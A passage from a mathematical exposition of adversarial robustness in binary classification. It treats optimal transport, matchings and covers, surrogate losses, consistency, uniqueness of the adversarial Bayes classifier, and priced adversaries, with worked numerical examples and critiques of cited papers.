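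The adversary's pairs form a matching. The inputs on which the classifier is vulnerable form a vertex cover, because the adversary can move both ends of any edge to the same point, where the classifier must get one of them wrong. Conversely, every vertex cover gives a classifier that is vulnerable only on the cover. This classifier assigns label 1 to points within epsilon of a class-1 input outside the cover, and label 0 to all others. No edge joins two inputs outside the cover, so any two of them from different classes are more than 2 epsilon apart, and the epsilon-balls around them do not overlap. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the adversary can move these inputs.

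If the inputs carry different masses, a matching can split the mass of a vertex among several edges, and the weight of a cover is the total mass of its vertices. In the example, the edges join 1.5 to 0 and 1.5 to 3. The point 1.5 alone is a cover of mass 0.7, and the only other cover without unnecessary vertices is {0, 3}, with mass 1. The optimal regions are therefore exactly those that contain [9, 11] and avoid both [−1, 1] and [2, 4], with any labels elsewhere.

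The equality between matchings and covers follows from linear programming. Let m_i be the masses of the class-0 inputs and n_j those of the class-1 inputs. The largest matching solves a linear programme whose dual is to

minimise Σ_i m_i u_i + Σ_j n_j v_j,

subject to u_i + v_j ≥ 1 on every edge and all the variables being non-negative. An optimal solution needs no variable above 1. If every u_i and v_j is 0 or 1, the ones mark a vertex cover. Fractions correspond to a randomised classifier, with u_i and v_j as its probabilities of error.

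Allowing fractions does not lower the minimum, because we can threshold them as we did with randomised classifiers. For t uniform on [0, 1], the class-0 inputs with u_i ≥ t and the class-1 inputs with v_j > 1 − t form a cover, whose expected weight equals the value of the fractional solution. Pydi and Jog reach the same conclusion by arguing that the corners of the feasible set have coordinates 0 and 1.

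To extend the finite case to general distributions, they round both distributions to finitely many points, solve the finite problem with a threshold slightly above 2 epsilon, and let the rounding error tend to 0. By Prokhorov's theorem, the optimal couplings of the rounded distributions have a weakly convergent subsequence. In the limit coupling, the mass of the pairs more than 2 epsilon apart is at most the supremum in Strassen's theorem, so this coupling is optimal.

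Bhagoji and colleagues also use an optimal coupling to construct the region. Their construction extends a standard proof of the König–Egerváry theorem to general distributions. For finite distributions, it starts with the class-0 inputs that have unmatched mass. It then adds all class-1 inputs within 2 epsilon of them, the class-0 partners of those inputs, all class-1 inputs within 2 epsilon of the partners, and so on. This process cannot reach a class-1 input with unmatched mass, because re-pairing the inputs along the path would then increase the matched mass. The classifier gives up every class-1 input the process reaches and every class-0 input it does not. These inputs form a cover, and their mass equals the matched mass.

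In the example, the process starts with the leftover class-0 mass at 0 and 3, adds the class-1 input at 1.5, and returns to 0 and 3. So the classifier gets the input at 1.5 wrong, as before.

### Unequal weights

If the classes have different weights, some mass from the more common class must stay unmatched. Let M be the largest mass we can match within distance 2 epsilon when class 0 has mass w0 and class 1 has mass w1. The value of the game is M, and for equal weights M = (1 − D)/2. This matching problem is called optimal partial transport, and Kim and Kwon base their statistical analysis of the two-class game on it.

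Pydi and Jog prove this formula in a slightly different form. Suppose w0 ≥ w1. They first choose a part of class 0 with the same mass as class 1, which amounts to choosing a distribution q with w1 q ≤ w0 p0. Matching q with p1 in the best possible way gives the value

w1 [ 1 − min over q of D(q, p1) ].

Their proof generalises Strassen's theorem to distributions of unequal mass, using the linear programme and the approximation described above. We can also derive the generalisation from the original theorem by adding one artificial point, a joker.

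Replace every distance above 3 epsilon by 3 epsilon, which does not affect which inputs are within 2 epsilon of each other. Place the joker at distance 2 epsilon from every input and give it class-1 mass w0 − w1. Both classes now have mass w0. The joker can absorb any class-0 mass at no cost, so the cheapest coupling pays only for the real class-1 mass that has no match, which is w1 − M. On the other side of Strassen's theorem, a set that contains the joker expands to the whole space and contributes nothing positive. The sets without the joker give

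w1 − M = sup over closed C of [ w1 p1(C) − w0 p0(C^(2 epsilon)) ].

The rest of the proof is the same as for equal weights. The points at distance at most epsilon from a suitable C form a region with risk arbitrarily close to M, and moving the matched pairs to their midpoints forces an error of at least M.

In the finite example, class 1 has mass 0.7 w1 available for matching at the point 1.5, and class 0 has mass w0, so the value is the smaller of the two. If class 0 makes up less than 7/17 of the data, about 41 per cent, the value is w0 and the classifier should label everything 1. Above that share, it should instead accept errors on the class-1 input at 1.5.

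Pydi and Jog's theorem for unequal weights shows that the duality gap is zero, but not that an optimal attack exists. Their generalisation of Strassen's theorem guarantees that some partial matching attains the maximum M, so the midpoint construction gives an optimal attack.

### Spaces without midpoints

The midpoint attack requires a midpoint between two points, meaning a third point at half their distance from each. A metric space has the midpoint property if every pair of its points has a midpoint. Every normed vector space has this property, but many other metric spaces do not.

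Suppose the space has only two points, 0 and 2, and the budget is epsilon = 1. Class 0 sits at the point 0 and class 1 at the point 2, with equal weights. The inputs are exactly 2 epsilon apart, so D = 0 and the formula gives 1/2. But the adversary cannot move either input, since the only other point is 2 away. A classifier that assigns class 0 to the point 0 and class 1 to the point 2 never errs, so the value is 0.

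This contradicts a lemma in Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper. Write A^(−epsilon) for the points whose whole ball of radius epsilon lies in A. For equal weights, 1 − 2R(A) equals p1(A^(−epsilon)) − p0(A^epsilon). Pydi and Jog state for every complete separable metric space that

sup over A of [ p1(A) − p0(A^(2 epsilon)) ] = sup over A of [ p1(A^(−epsilon)) − p0(A^epsilon) ].

In the two-point example the left side is 0, but the right side is 1, as the region {2} shows.

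The error is in the second half of their proof, which replaces an expansion by 2 epsilon with two successive expansions by epsilon. Two expansions by epsilon never reach farther than one by 2 epsilon, but they may not reach as far. In the two-point example, expanding {2} by 2 gives both points, but expanding it twice by 1 gives only {2}. The step was correct in Pydi and Jog's 2019 paper because they worked in a Hilbert space, where two expansions by epsilon are equivalent to one by 2 epsilon. The later paper's formula for the value is affected by the same mistake because it is stated without the midpoint property. Its minimax theorems for general spaces do assume the property, so the two-point example does not contradict them.

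The construction of a good region from Strassen's theorem uses only the triangle inequality, so U ≤ (1 − D)/2 holds in every complete separable metric space. In a space without midpoints, the formula can overstate the value.

The formula of Bhagoji and colleagues avoids the problem by using a different cost. A pair costs 0 if the adversary can move both inputs to a common point, and 1 otherwise. In a normed space this is the same as the cost that defines D. In the two-point space the cost is 1, which gives the correct value, 0. The attack moves each matched pair to a common point, which need not be a midpoint. For example, if inputs are whole numbers and the budget is 1, the points 0 and 1 have no midpoint, but the adversary can move both to 0. If the budget is 1.5, the points 0 and 3 are exactly 2 epsilon apart, but the adversary cannot move them to a common point, so D again counts a match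 that the adversary cannot use.

The zero duality gap therefore does not depend on midpoints, although the formula with the threshold 2 epsilon does. For finite distributions, we can draw an edge between two inputs whenever the adversary can move both to the same point, and the argument about matchings and covers then works in any metric space. For general distributions, the proofs by Fan's theorem and by capacities give a zero gap whenever closed balls are compact.

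Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem also covers adversaries whose options are not balls, even those that turn inputs into objects of another kind. It requires the set of options to be closed and upper hemicontinuous, which means that any open set containing all the options at x must also contain all the options at inputs sufficiently close to x. Compact balls satisfy this condition, but closed balls in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space do not. Let e_n be orthogonal unit vectors. Removing the points (1 + 1/n) e_n from the space leaves an open set that contains the unit ball around the origin but not the one around e_n/n, however large n is. The proof by midpoints is needed in such spaces.

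### Capacities and transport compared

The two proofs give different information about the equilibrium.

| | Capacities | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces | Closed balls are compact | Complete, separable, with midpoints |
| Value | Exists | Equals the largest matched mass |
| Attack | One pair, optimal for all weights | Explicit, but built for given weights |
| Region | Optimal | Arbitrarily close to optimal |

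The finite example shows the difference between the attacks. The midpoint attack in the table of perturbed distributions is optimal for equal weights. Its matching leaves some class-0 mass at 0 and 3, because moving that mass would not increase the error at equal weights. But if class 0 makes up 30 per cent of the data, the same attack forces an error of only 0.21, although the value is 0.30. If the adversary instead moves all of class 0 to 0.75 and 2.25 and still splits the class-1 mass at 1.5 evenly, the Bayes error is the smaller of w0 and 0.7 w1. This attack is optimal for every weight, and its two perturbed distributions are a least favourable pair of the kind that Huber and Strassen's theorem provides.

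A matching is easier to check, however, because if a coupling and a region give the same bound, both are optimal, as with the two bell curves. Pydi and Jog use this method to solve the game for several families of distributions on the line. For example, let class 0 be uniform on [0, 2] and class 1 uniform on [1, 3], with equal weights and a budget of 0.25. Pairing each class-0 input between 0.5 and 2 with the class-1 input that is 0.5 larger matches three quarters of each class, so the value is at least 0.375. Under attack, a threshold at 1.5 misclassifies class-0 inputs above 1.25 and class-1 inputs below 1.75, which gives the same risk of 0.375.

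The transport proof does not always give an optimal region, because there may be no set C that attains the supremum in Strassen's theorem. Pydi and Jog therefore claim only approximate equilibria for general spaces with midpoints. The adversarial Bayes classifier constructed from near-optimal regions provides the missing optimal region. Together with the midpoint attack, it forms a pure equilibrium in every complete separable normed space, for equal or unequal class weights.

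## The same game with training losses, and whether the equilibrium is unique

Networks are trained by minimising a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors. Almost every small change to a network leaves the error count unchanged, so the gradient can't be used to guide training, and minimising the count on a sample is NP-hard in general. Adversarial training evaluates the surrogate loss at the worst point within the budget of each input, which defines a new zero-sum game. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this game also has a value and an equilibrium. Whether solving it also solves the original game depends on whether the optimal region is unique in a suitable sense.

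### The game with a surrogate loss

The network gives each input a score f(x), and the classifier labels x as 1 if the score is positive. A class-1 input with score a costs φ(a), and a class-0 input costs φ(−a). The function φ never increases, and it tends to 0 as a grows, so confident correct answers cost little. Common choices are the exponential loss e^(−a), the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−a)) and the hinge loss, which is the larger of 1 − a and 0. The adversarial surrogate risk is

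R_φ(f) = w1 E_p1[ sup φ(f(x')) ] + w0 E_p0[ sup φ(−f(x')) ],

where each supremum runs over the points x' within epsilon of x.

If the adversary commits to an attack first, the classifier can choose its score separately at each point. Let η(x) be the share of class 1 among the perturbed inputs at x. A score of a costs on average

C(η, a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a)

there. Write C*(η) for the lowest such cost over all scores a, including plus and minus infinity. The adversary therefore looks for the attack with the largest average of C*(η(x)) over the perturbed inputs. For the error count, C*(η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η, and the average is the Bayes error.

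For the exponential loss, the best score is ½ ln(η/(1 − η)), and C*(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). Take the bell curves with means −1 and 1, equal weights and a budget of 0.5. If the adversary shifts the means to −0.5 and 0.5, then η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the best score is x/2, and the loss is e^(−1/8) ≈ 0.882. If the classifier commits to x/2 first, the adversary can do no better than the same shift, so the loss is again 0.882 and both the score and the attack are optimal.

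Without an adversary, the best score is x, with a loss of 0.607. Under attack, the loss of x rises to 1, the same as for a score that is zero everywhere. Both x and x/2 put the boundary at 0, so they make the same errors, but the surrogate loss penalises x more because it is steeper and therefore more confident near the boundary.

### Strong duality and complementary slackness

Frank and Niles-Weed's theorems hold for all finite Borel measures on Euclidean space, with or without densities, and for every norm. The loss must be non-negative, non-increasing and lower semicontinuous, and it must tend to 0, but it need not be convex. Under these conditions the duality gap is zero, and an optimal attack and an optimal Borel score both exist, though the score may take infinite values.

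They also characterise the optimal pairs. A score f* and an attack (p0*, p1*) are both optimal exactly when they satisfy two conditions, known as complementary slackness:

- **The attack is worst for the score.** E_p1*[φ(f*)] equals E_p1[sup φ(f*(x'))], and E_p0*[φ(−f*)] equals E_p0[sup φ(−f*(x'))].
- **The score is best for the attack.** C(η*(x), f*(x)) = C*(η*(x)) at almost every perturbed input x, where η* is the share of class 1 under the attack.

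These conditions describe an equilibrium. They also reduce the classifier's problem to ordinary training on the perturbed data, where it can choose the best score at each point separately. This is impossible on the original data, because the adversary can make the loss at one input depend on the score at another.

Frank and Niles-Weed note that if both classes have densities and the norm is strictly convex, as the Euclidean norm is, a theorem of Heikki Jylhä implies that transport maps can carry out the optimal attack. In that case, restricting the adversary to maps does not create a duality gap. Frank and Niles-Weed leave open whether such maps exist for norms like the maximum norm, which researchers often use for images.

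### The proof by convex duality

**A convex relaxation.** If φ is not convex, R_φ need not be convex either. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore replace φ(f) and φ(−f) by two separate functions, h1 and h0, which give the losses of the two classes at each point. They minimise

Θ(h0, h1) = w1 E_p1[ sup h1(x') ] + w0 E_p0[ sup h0(x') ]

subject to η h1(x) + (1 − η) h0(x) ≥ C*(η) for every x and every η between 0 and 1. Θ is convex because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema. Every score f gives a permitted pair, so the relaxation can only lower the minimum. It amounts to letting the classifier draw its score at random at each point, with the adversary responding to the average losses.

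**Duality on a compact set.** Suppose first that the data lie in a compact set. The Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem concerns two convex functions Θ and Ξ on a normed space. If both are finite at some point where Θ is continuous, then

inf over h of [ Θ(h) + Ξ(h) ] = max over q of [ −Θ*(q) − Ξ*(−q) ],

where q runs over the continuous linear functionals and Θ*(q) is the supremum of q(h) − Θ(h) over h. Here h is a pair of continuous functions on the set of points within the adversary's reach, and Ξ is 0 for permitted pairs and infinite for all others. By the Riesz representation theorem, q is a pair of finite signed measures.

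The term −Ξ*(−q) is the lowest loss any permitted pair achieves on data distributed as q, which is the average of C*(η). It is minus infinity if either measure takes negative values. The term Θ*(q) is 0 if q is a permitted attack, because the average of h after the attack cannot exceed the average of the supremum of h before the attack. Otherwise, Strassen's theorem provides a continuous function that violates this inequality, and scaling this function up without bound makes Θ*(q) infinite. The right-hand side is therefore the adversary's problem, and by the duality theorem some attack attains the maximum.

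On an unbounded space, some linear functionals on the bounded continuous functions do not correspond to finite measures. Functions that vanish at infinity avoid this problem, but they violate the constraint far from the origin, where both losses would have to approach 0. Frank and Niles-Weed therefore restrict the data to a ball of radius n, apply the result there, and take the limit of both sides as n grows. Fan's theorem would avoid the limiting argument, since the set of attacks is compact even when the data are unbounded.

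The optimal h0 and h1 might not come from a single score f. For the exponential loss, however, the constraint simplifies to h0 h1 ≥ 1, so we can lower h0 to 1/h1 without breaking the constraint or raising Θ. The score f = −ln h1 then has losses h1 and h0, so the relaxation does not lower the minimum.

Frank and Niles-Weed still have to show that an optimal pair exists. They take a sequence of pairs whose values approach the minimum and compare it with a fixed optimal attack. Near-optimal pairs approximately satisfy complementary slackness, and C* is strictly concave for the exponential loss, so the losses at the moved inputs converge along a subsequence. The worst-case losses at the original inputs converge with them. The lower limit of the h1 sequence and the upper limit of the h0 sequence then form a permitted pair that attains the minimum.

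### One function and one attack for every loss

Let f* be an optimal score for the exponential loss, chosen as above, and define

η̂(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2 f*(x))).

By complementary slackness, η̂ equals the share of class 1 at almost every perturbed input. The optimal attack moves almost every class-1 input to a point where η̂ is lowest within its reach, and almost every class-0 input to one where η̂ is highest. Both properties can be stated without reference to the exponential loss.

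To get an optimal score for another loss φ, Frank and Niles-Weed take the smallest score that minimises C(η̂(x), a) at each x. This score never decreases as η̂ increases, so the worst points are still those where η̂ is lowest for one class and highest for the other. Both slackness conditions hold, and the same attack is optimal for φ. In the bell curve example, η̂(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the score x/2 for the exponential loss, x for the logistic loss, and, for the hinge loss, −1 to the left of the boundary and 1 to the right.

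The function η̂ must have a value everywhere, but the attack determines the share of class 1 only where it puts data, and the adversary could exploit poorly chosen values elsewhere. In the capacity proof, Huber and Strassen's likelihood ratio π played the role of η̂. On the perturbed data, η̂ = w1 π/(w0 + w1 π), and changing the cut-off on η̂ gives optimal regions for other class weights.

We can make the connection between the attacks precise. Since C* is concave and equals 0 at η = 0 and η = 1, it is a weighted sum or integral of tent functions

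min( (1 − c) η, c (1 − η) ), with c between 0 and 1,

whose non-negative weights depend on φ. The average of each tent is a Bayes error, computed after multiplying the weight of class 0 by c and that of class 1 by 1 − c. The least favourable pair of Huber and Strassen maximises all these errors at once, so it is an optimal attack for every φ.

Conversely, the exponential loss gives positive weight to the tent at every c. An attack optimal for this loss must therefore maximise the Bayes error at almost every class weight, and by continuity at every one. The hinge loss uses only the tent at c = 1/2, so its optimal attacks are the same as those for the error count.

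The finite example from the optimal transport proof shows the difference. The midpoint attack, which left some class-0 mass at 0 and 3, gives an exponential loss of 0.70. Moving all of class 0 to 0.75 and 2.25 raises this to 0.84. The hinge loss is 0.70 for both attacks.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) states that an optimal attack for a surrogate loss is always optimal for the error count too. The formula with tents shows that this holds for every loss that leads to the right labels without an adversary, because such a loss cannot have a flat C* around η = 1/2.

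### Whether this explains transfer attacks

Frank and Niles-Weed's explanation of transfer attacks rests on the expectation that an optimal attack also succeeds against a network whose risk is merely close to the optimum. A short calculation supports this expectation. Let V be the optimal surrogate risk, and suppose that a network f has a risk of V + delta. Then

V + delta = R_φ(f) ≥ loss of f under the fixed optimal attack ≥ V.

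The fixed attack therefore comes within delta of the worst attack on f, even though the adversary chose it without seeing f. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) use this inequality in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* to study sequences of scores that approach the optimum.

However, no one has shown that delta is small for trained networks. Bhagoji and colleagues found a shortfall even for robustly trained ones. Frank cites a defence that correctly classified 71 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, under attack, whereas another model achieved over 99 per cent without an adversary. If most of this difference could be avoided, delta is large and the inequality gives only a weak guarantee.

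The guarantee disappears when V = 0, for example when the classes lie more than 2 epsilon apart. Every permitted attack is then optimal, including leaving every point where it is. If two networks still share adversarial examples on such data, the cause must be something they have in common, such as their architecture or training method.

The attack in the theorem also differs from those in the experiments. Researchers usually compute a transfer attack against one network, and a best reply to one classifier need not be an optimal attack. Frank and Niles-Weed describe computing optimal attacks as an open problem.

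An attack can also transfer between networks that are far from optimal. With the bell curves, shifting each class by 0.5 towards the other is the worst attack on every increasing score, even one with a large risk. The theorem gives one sufficient condition for transfer, but the evidence does not show that this condition explains the transfer seen in practice.

### When two optimal regions count as the same

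There could be more than one equilibrium because there are several optimal attacks or several optimal regions. Kim and Kwon state that the optimal attack is unique if the classes have densities and the cost of moving inputs satisfies certain conditions. No such result can hold for an adversary who moves inputs at no cost within a hard budget, because every attack is optimal when the classes are far apart.

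In ordinary classification, two regions count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. Such regions can have different adversarial risks, so uniqueness of the optimal region needs a new definition. Frank bases one on the fact that unions and intersections of optimal regions are optimal. Two optimal regions A1 and A2 are equivalent up to degeneracy if every Borel set between A1 ∩ A2 and A1 ∪ A2 is also optimal. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal regions are equivalent in this sense.

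For example, let class 0 have mass 0.1, spread evenly over [−1/4, 1/4], and let class 1 have mass 0.9, spread evenly over the rest of [−1, 1]. With a budget of 1/8, labelling everything 1 is optimal and gives a risk of 0.1. The classifier can also label any part of [−1/8, 1/8] as 0 without changing the risk, because no class-1 input can be moved past the edge of this interval and every class-0 input can still reach a point with label 1.

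Frank calls a set with this freedom degenerate. It makes no difference under attack, but it can matter without one: labelling the whole interval 0 halves the clean error from 0.10 to 0.05. (Frank's paper puts the reduction near 0.2, which is more than the total mass of class 0.)

If the classes have densities and the budget is positive, Frank proves that each of the following is equivalent to uniqueness up to degeneracy:

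- All optimal regions have the same error on class 0, and hence also on class 1.
- Some optimal attack puts no mass where the two perturbed classes are equally likely, that is, where η* = 1/2.

In one dimension, this theory gives a method for finding the optimal regions. When the classes have densities, every optimal region is equivalent to one whose intervals and gaps are all longer than 2 epsilon. If the densities are continuous, a small shift of an endpoint of such a region cannot change the risk to first order. At a left endpoint a, the weighted density of class 1 at a + epsilon must therefore equal that of class 0 at a − epsilon. A similar equation holds at right endpoints. Comparing the risks of the regions built from the solutions to these equations then identifies the optimal ones.

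### Normal distributions and an example that is never unique

For two normal distributions with equal variances and equal weights, the optimal region is unique up to degeneracy exactly when the adversary's budget epsilon is less than half the distance between the means. Below that budget, the shifted densities cross at a single point, so η* = 1/2 only there. At or above that budget, the adversary can make the classes identical, and both the empty set and the whole line are optimal. These two sets are not equivalent, because a classifier that assigns label 1 only at a single point near the data has a risk above 1/2.

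This failure depends on the equal weights. If one class is more common, η* differs from 1/2 everywhere once the classes are identical, and the optimal region is unique at every budget.

Suppose both classes have mean 0 and equal weights, with standard deviation 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 0. The optimal region is then an interval (−b, b), unique up to degeneracy at every budget. Without an adversary, b is 1.36. With a budget of 0.5, b is 2.35, so each endpoint moves by almost twice the budget. At that budget, the interval (−1.36, 1.36) has an adversarial risk of 0.519, which is worse than giving every input the same label. The wider interval has a risk of 0.455.

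Frank also states this result for unequal weights, provided that class 1 has the higher weighted peak. But the result can fail when class 1 is rare. Suppose class 1 has weight 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, and class 0 has standard deviation 1. With a budget of 0.5, the interval from Frank's formula has a risk of about 0.69, whereas labelling everything as class 0 has a risk of 0.1.

Let the inputs be uniform on [−1, 1], with class 1 making up one quarter of those to the left of 0 and three quarters of those to the right. Without an adversary, the threshold at 0 is the only optimal classifier, up to changes on sets of probability zero. With any positive budget epsilon up to 1/3, the optimal classifier is never unique, because every threshold between −epsilon and epsilon achieves the minimum risk of 1/4 + 3 epsilon/4. For example, with a budget of 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2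 has a risk of 0.4.

| Threshold | Class-0 errors under attack | Class-1 errors under attack | Total under attack | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Moving the threshold to the right trades class-0 errors for class-1 errors one for one, so the regions are not equivalent. For budgets of 1/3 or more, the empty set and the whole line are both optimal, so the optimal region is not unique for any positive budget. The clean errors differ, however, and a threshold at 0 loses no accuracy on clean data.

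As the budget shrinks to zero, the optimal thresholds in this example all approach 0. *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. Under a condition that makes the ordinary Bayes classifier unique, the optimal regions converge to it on every compact set, and their distance from it is at most of order epsilon^(1/(d+2)) in d dimensions. It remains open whether, for sufficiently regular data, the optimal region is unique up to degeneracy at every small enough budget.

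### When minimising a convex loss is enough

Training ideally produces a sequence of scores whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum. A loss is adversarially consistent for given data if, for every such sequence, the adversarial risk of the resulting classifiers approaches U, the smallest possible error rate under attack. Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent for all data exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope. The exponential, logistic and hinge losses meet this condition.

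Laurent Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that, with an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for all data. Frank and Niles-Weed adapt their counterexample. Both classes are uniform on the same ball, and the adversary's budget equals the ball's diameter. The nth score is 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. Its surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches the minimum, φ(0), as n grows. But the adversary can always move a class-0 input to the centre and a class-1 input away from it, so the error rate is 1 for every n, although the optimum is 1/2. The limiting score, zero everywhere, gives an optimal classifier. The scores approaching it fail because their tiny differences in value produce different labels.

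Frank and Niles-Weed prove that a continuous loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when

½ φ(a) + ½ φ(−a) < φ(0) for some score a.

At a point where both classes are equally likely, committing to a label must therefore give a lower average loss than a score of zero. This keeps near-optimal scores away from zero, where small changes flip labels. No convex loss φ satisfies the inequality, because convexity makes the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) at least φ(0). One loss that satisfies it is the rho-margin loss, which is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at rho, and stays there. Its average at rho and −rho is 1/2, compared with 1 at zero. Losses that satisfy the inequality are harder to minimise because they are not convex.

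A convex loss can still be adversarially consistent for particular data. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, considers data with densities and continuous losses that satisfy two conditions: the loss is consistent without an adversary, and a score of zero minimizes the expected loss when the classes are equally likely. The usual convex losses meet these conditions. Any loss that meets them is adversarially consistent for the data exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

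Suppose first that it is unique. An optimal attack then puts no mass where η* = 1/2, so η* is bounded away from 1/2 on all but an arbitrarily small share of the perturbed inputs. Outside that small share, near-optimal scores must have the correct sign and stay away from zero. By approximate complementary slackness, the worst loss within reach of an original input is usually close to the loss at its perturbed input, so the adversary cannot find many additional errors. This direction does not need densities if there is an optimal attack that puts no mass where η* = 1/2, as there is whenever U = 0.

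If the optimal region is not unique, Frank constructs a sequence of scores whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum but whose classification risk does not. The sets where η̂ > 1/2 and where η̂ ≥ 1/2 are both optimal, but some set B between them is not. Each score in the sequence is optimal for the surrogate wherever η̂ differs from 1/2. Where η̂ = 1/2, it is 1/n inside B and −1/n outside, so the classifier always uses the region B.

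In the example where the equilibrium is never unique, with a budget of 0.2, η̂ equals 1/2 throughout [−0.2, 0.2]. We can let B be the point 0 together with everything above 0.2. The adversarial risk of B is 0.475, while the optimum is 0.40, so minimising a convex loss perfectly in the limit can still leave avoidable errors. For the bell curves with a budget of 0.5, however, the usual convex losses are consistent.

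### How quickly the error rate follows the loss

Consistency does not determine how small the surrogate risk must be before the error rate is close to U. For the rho-margin loss, a classifier's excess adversarial risk is at most its excess surrogate risk. This holds because the loss is never less than the error count and the two games have the same value. The values are equal because C*(η) is the smaller of η and 1 − η for both the rho-margin loss and the error count.

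Frank's 2025 paper gives bounds for other losses. Suppose some optimal attack for φ keeps η* at least α away from 1/2 at almost every perturbed input, and C*(1/2 − α) < φ(0). Then

excess adversarial risk ≤ 2.62 · (excess surrogate risk) / ( φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α) ),

where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. Losses that are consistent for every distribution satisfy the condition with α = 0, so for them the bound applies to all data. If U = 0, the excess adversarial risk is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by φ(0).

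The condition must hold for the attacked data, and it can fail there even when it holds for the clean data. In the example where uniqueness always fails, the share of class 1 is always 1/4 or 3/4, so α would be 1/4 without an adversary. But every optimal attack creates a region where the classes are equally likely, so no positive α works. If we separate the two halves by a gap of at least 2 epsilon, leaving the data where they are becomes an optimal attack. The bound then holds with α = 1/4, and the excess adversarial risk is at most about 5 times the excess hinge loss, or 20 times the excess exponential loss. Frank leaves open which data guarantee a positive α under attack.

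For two normal distributions with equal variances, η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 near the boundary, so no positive α works. Frank proves a weaker bound that applies whenever the optimal region is unique up to degeneracy. This bound depends on how much perturbed data lies near η* = 1/2. As the budget approaches half the distance between the means, the perturbed classes become harder to distinguish and the bound weakens, until uniqueness and the bound both fail at that budget.

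## Adversaries who pay to move and classifiers from a fixed family

The equilibrium in plain decision regions depends on the adversary being able to move inputs without penalty within the budget, and on the classifier being able to use any region. If the adversary is penalised for moving inputs, or if the classifier must come from a limited family, the duality gap can be positive and randomisation can help. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether randomised classifiers are more robust. Differences in these rules explain much of the conflict.

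### A price for moving

In the bell curve example, the optimal attack shifts every input by the full budget, even where the move causes no error. Pinot and colleagues consider this unrealistic because, for instance, someone attacking a self-driving car would have to alter every image its camera receives on every trip. They call the resulting equilibrium trivial and study an adversary who has a reason to avoid useless moves.

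This adversary still has a budget, but its payoff is now

error rate − λ · (cost of the attack),

where the price λ lies between 0 and 1. The cost is either the share of inputs moved, which stands for a limit on queries to the classifier, or the average distance moved. Pinot and colleagues prove that with either cost the game has no pure equilibrium.

The proof starts from the adversary's best reply to a fixed region that the classifier labels 1. Because the adversary is penalized for each move, it moves an input only if that causes a new error. It therefore moves out the class-1 inputs just inside the region but leaves the class-0 inputs there, because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip just inside the boundary then contains only class 0. Relabeling the strip as 0 would lower the error, so the region is not a best reply to the attack.

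When moves carry no penalty, the adversary can prevent such a swap by shifting all the other inputs too, as it does with the bell curves. If moves are penalized, a best reply to a fixed region never includes those extra moves.

The theorem assumes that the classifier uses the sign of a continuous score, that the adversary sends each input of a class to a single destination, and that the budget is below 1, so that every successful move gains the adversary more than the penalty for moving. It also assumes that both classes have data everywhere in the input space. Without this last assumption, a pure equilibrium can exist. For example, if the classes lie more than 2 epsilon apart, a classifier can correctly label every point the adversary can move the data to, and the adversary's best reply is to leave the data unchanged.

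The theorem needs a further condition, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary. Suppose both classes have the same distribution and class 1 makes up 60 per cent of the data. Labelling everything 1 is optimal on the clean data, and the adversary cannot gain by moving anything. Labelling everything 1 and moving nothing therefore form a pure equilibrium for any positive penalty on movement. Such an equilibrium exists whenever a constant label is optimal without an adversary.

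Pinot and colleagues also conclude that the duality gap is always positive and that no deterministic classifier can be the most robust, but neither conclusion follows from the theorem. Even when the gap is zero, there may be no equilibrium because a player has no optimal strategy. When the gap is positive, one deterministic classifier may still be more robust than all the others.

### Two points and a coin

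A small example has both a positive duality gap and a best region. Let the budget be 1, put all of class 0 at 0 and all of class 1 at 1.5, and give the classes equal weights. The adversary incurs a penalty of 0.2 per unit of mass moved. It cannot move either class onto the other's starting point, but it can move both into [0.5, 1], where their reachable intervals overlap.

A region can label both points correctly and give the whole overlap one label, say 0. The adversary then moves class 1 into the overlap, which causes an error rate of 0.5 and costs 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1, for a payoff of 0.4. No region gives the adversary a lower payoff, because the adversary can attack both classes if the overlap contains both labels, and gets at least 0.5 without moving if the region mislabels either point.

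If the classifier instead labels each input in the overlap by tossing a fair coin, moving a class there causes an error only half the time. Each class then yields the adversary 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, for a total of 0.3. The adversary can also guarantee 0.3 by moving both classes to the same point of the overlap, because every classifier then has an error of 0.5 and the attack costs 0.2. The coin-tossing classifier and this attack form an equilibrium with value 0.3, whereas plain regions leave a gap of 0.1.

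The same calculation works for other prices.

| Price λ | Best region | Best randomised classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

At a price of 0.2, the adversary causes an error rate of 0.5 against both the region and the coin. The coin lowers the adversary's payoff only by making it pay to move both classes instead of one. Above a price of 0.5, attacking the coin costs more than it gains, so the adversary doesn't move and the classifier makes no errors. The region still has an error rate of 0.5, because a move that is certain to succeed is worth any price below 1. In this example, randomisation reduces errors only if the price is high enough to deter the attack.

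### Why thresholding no longer works

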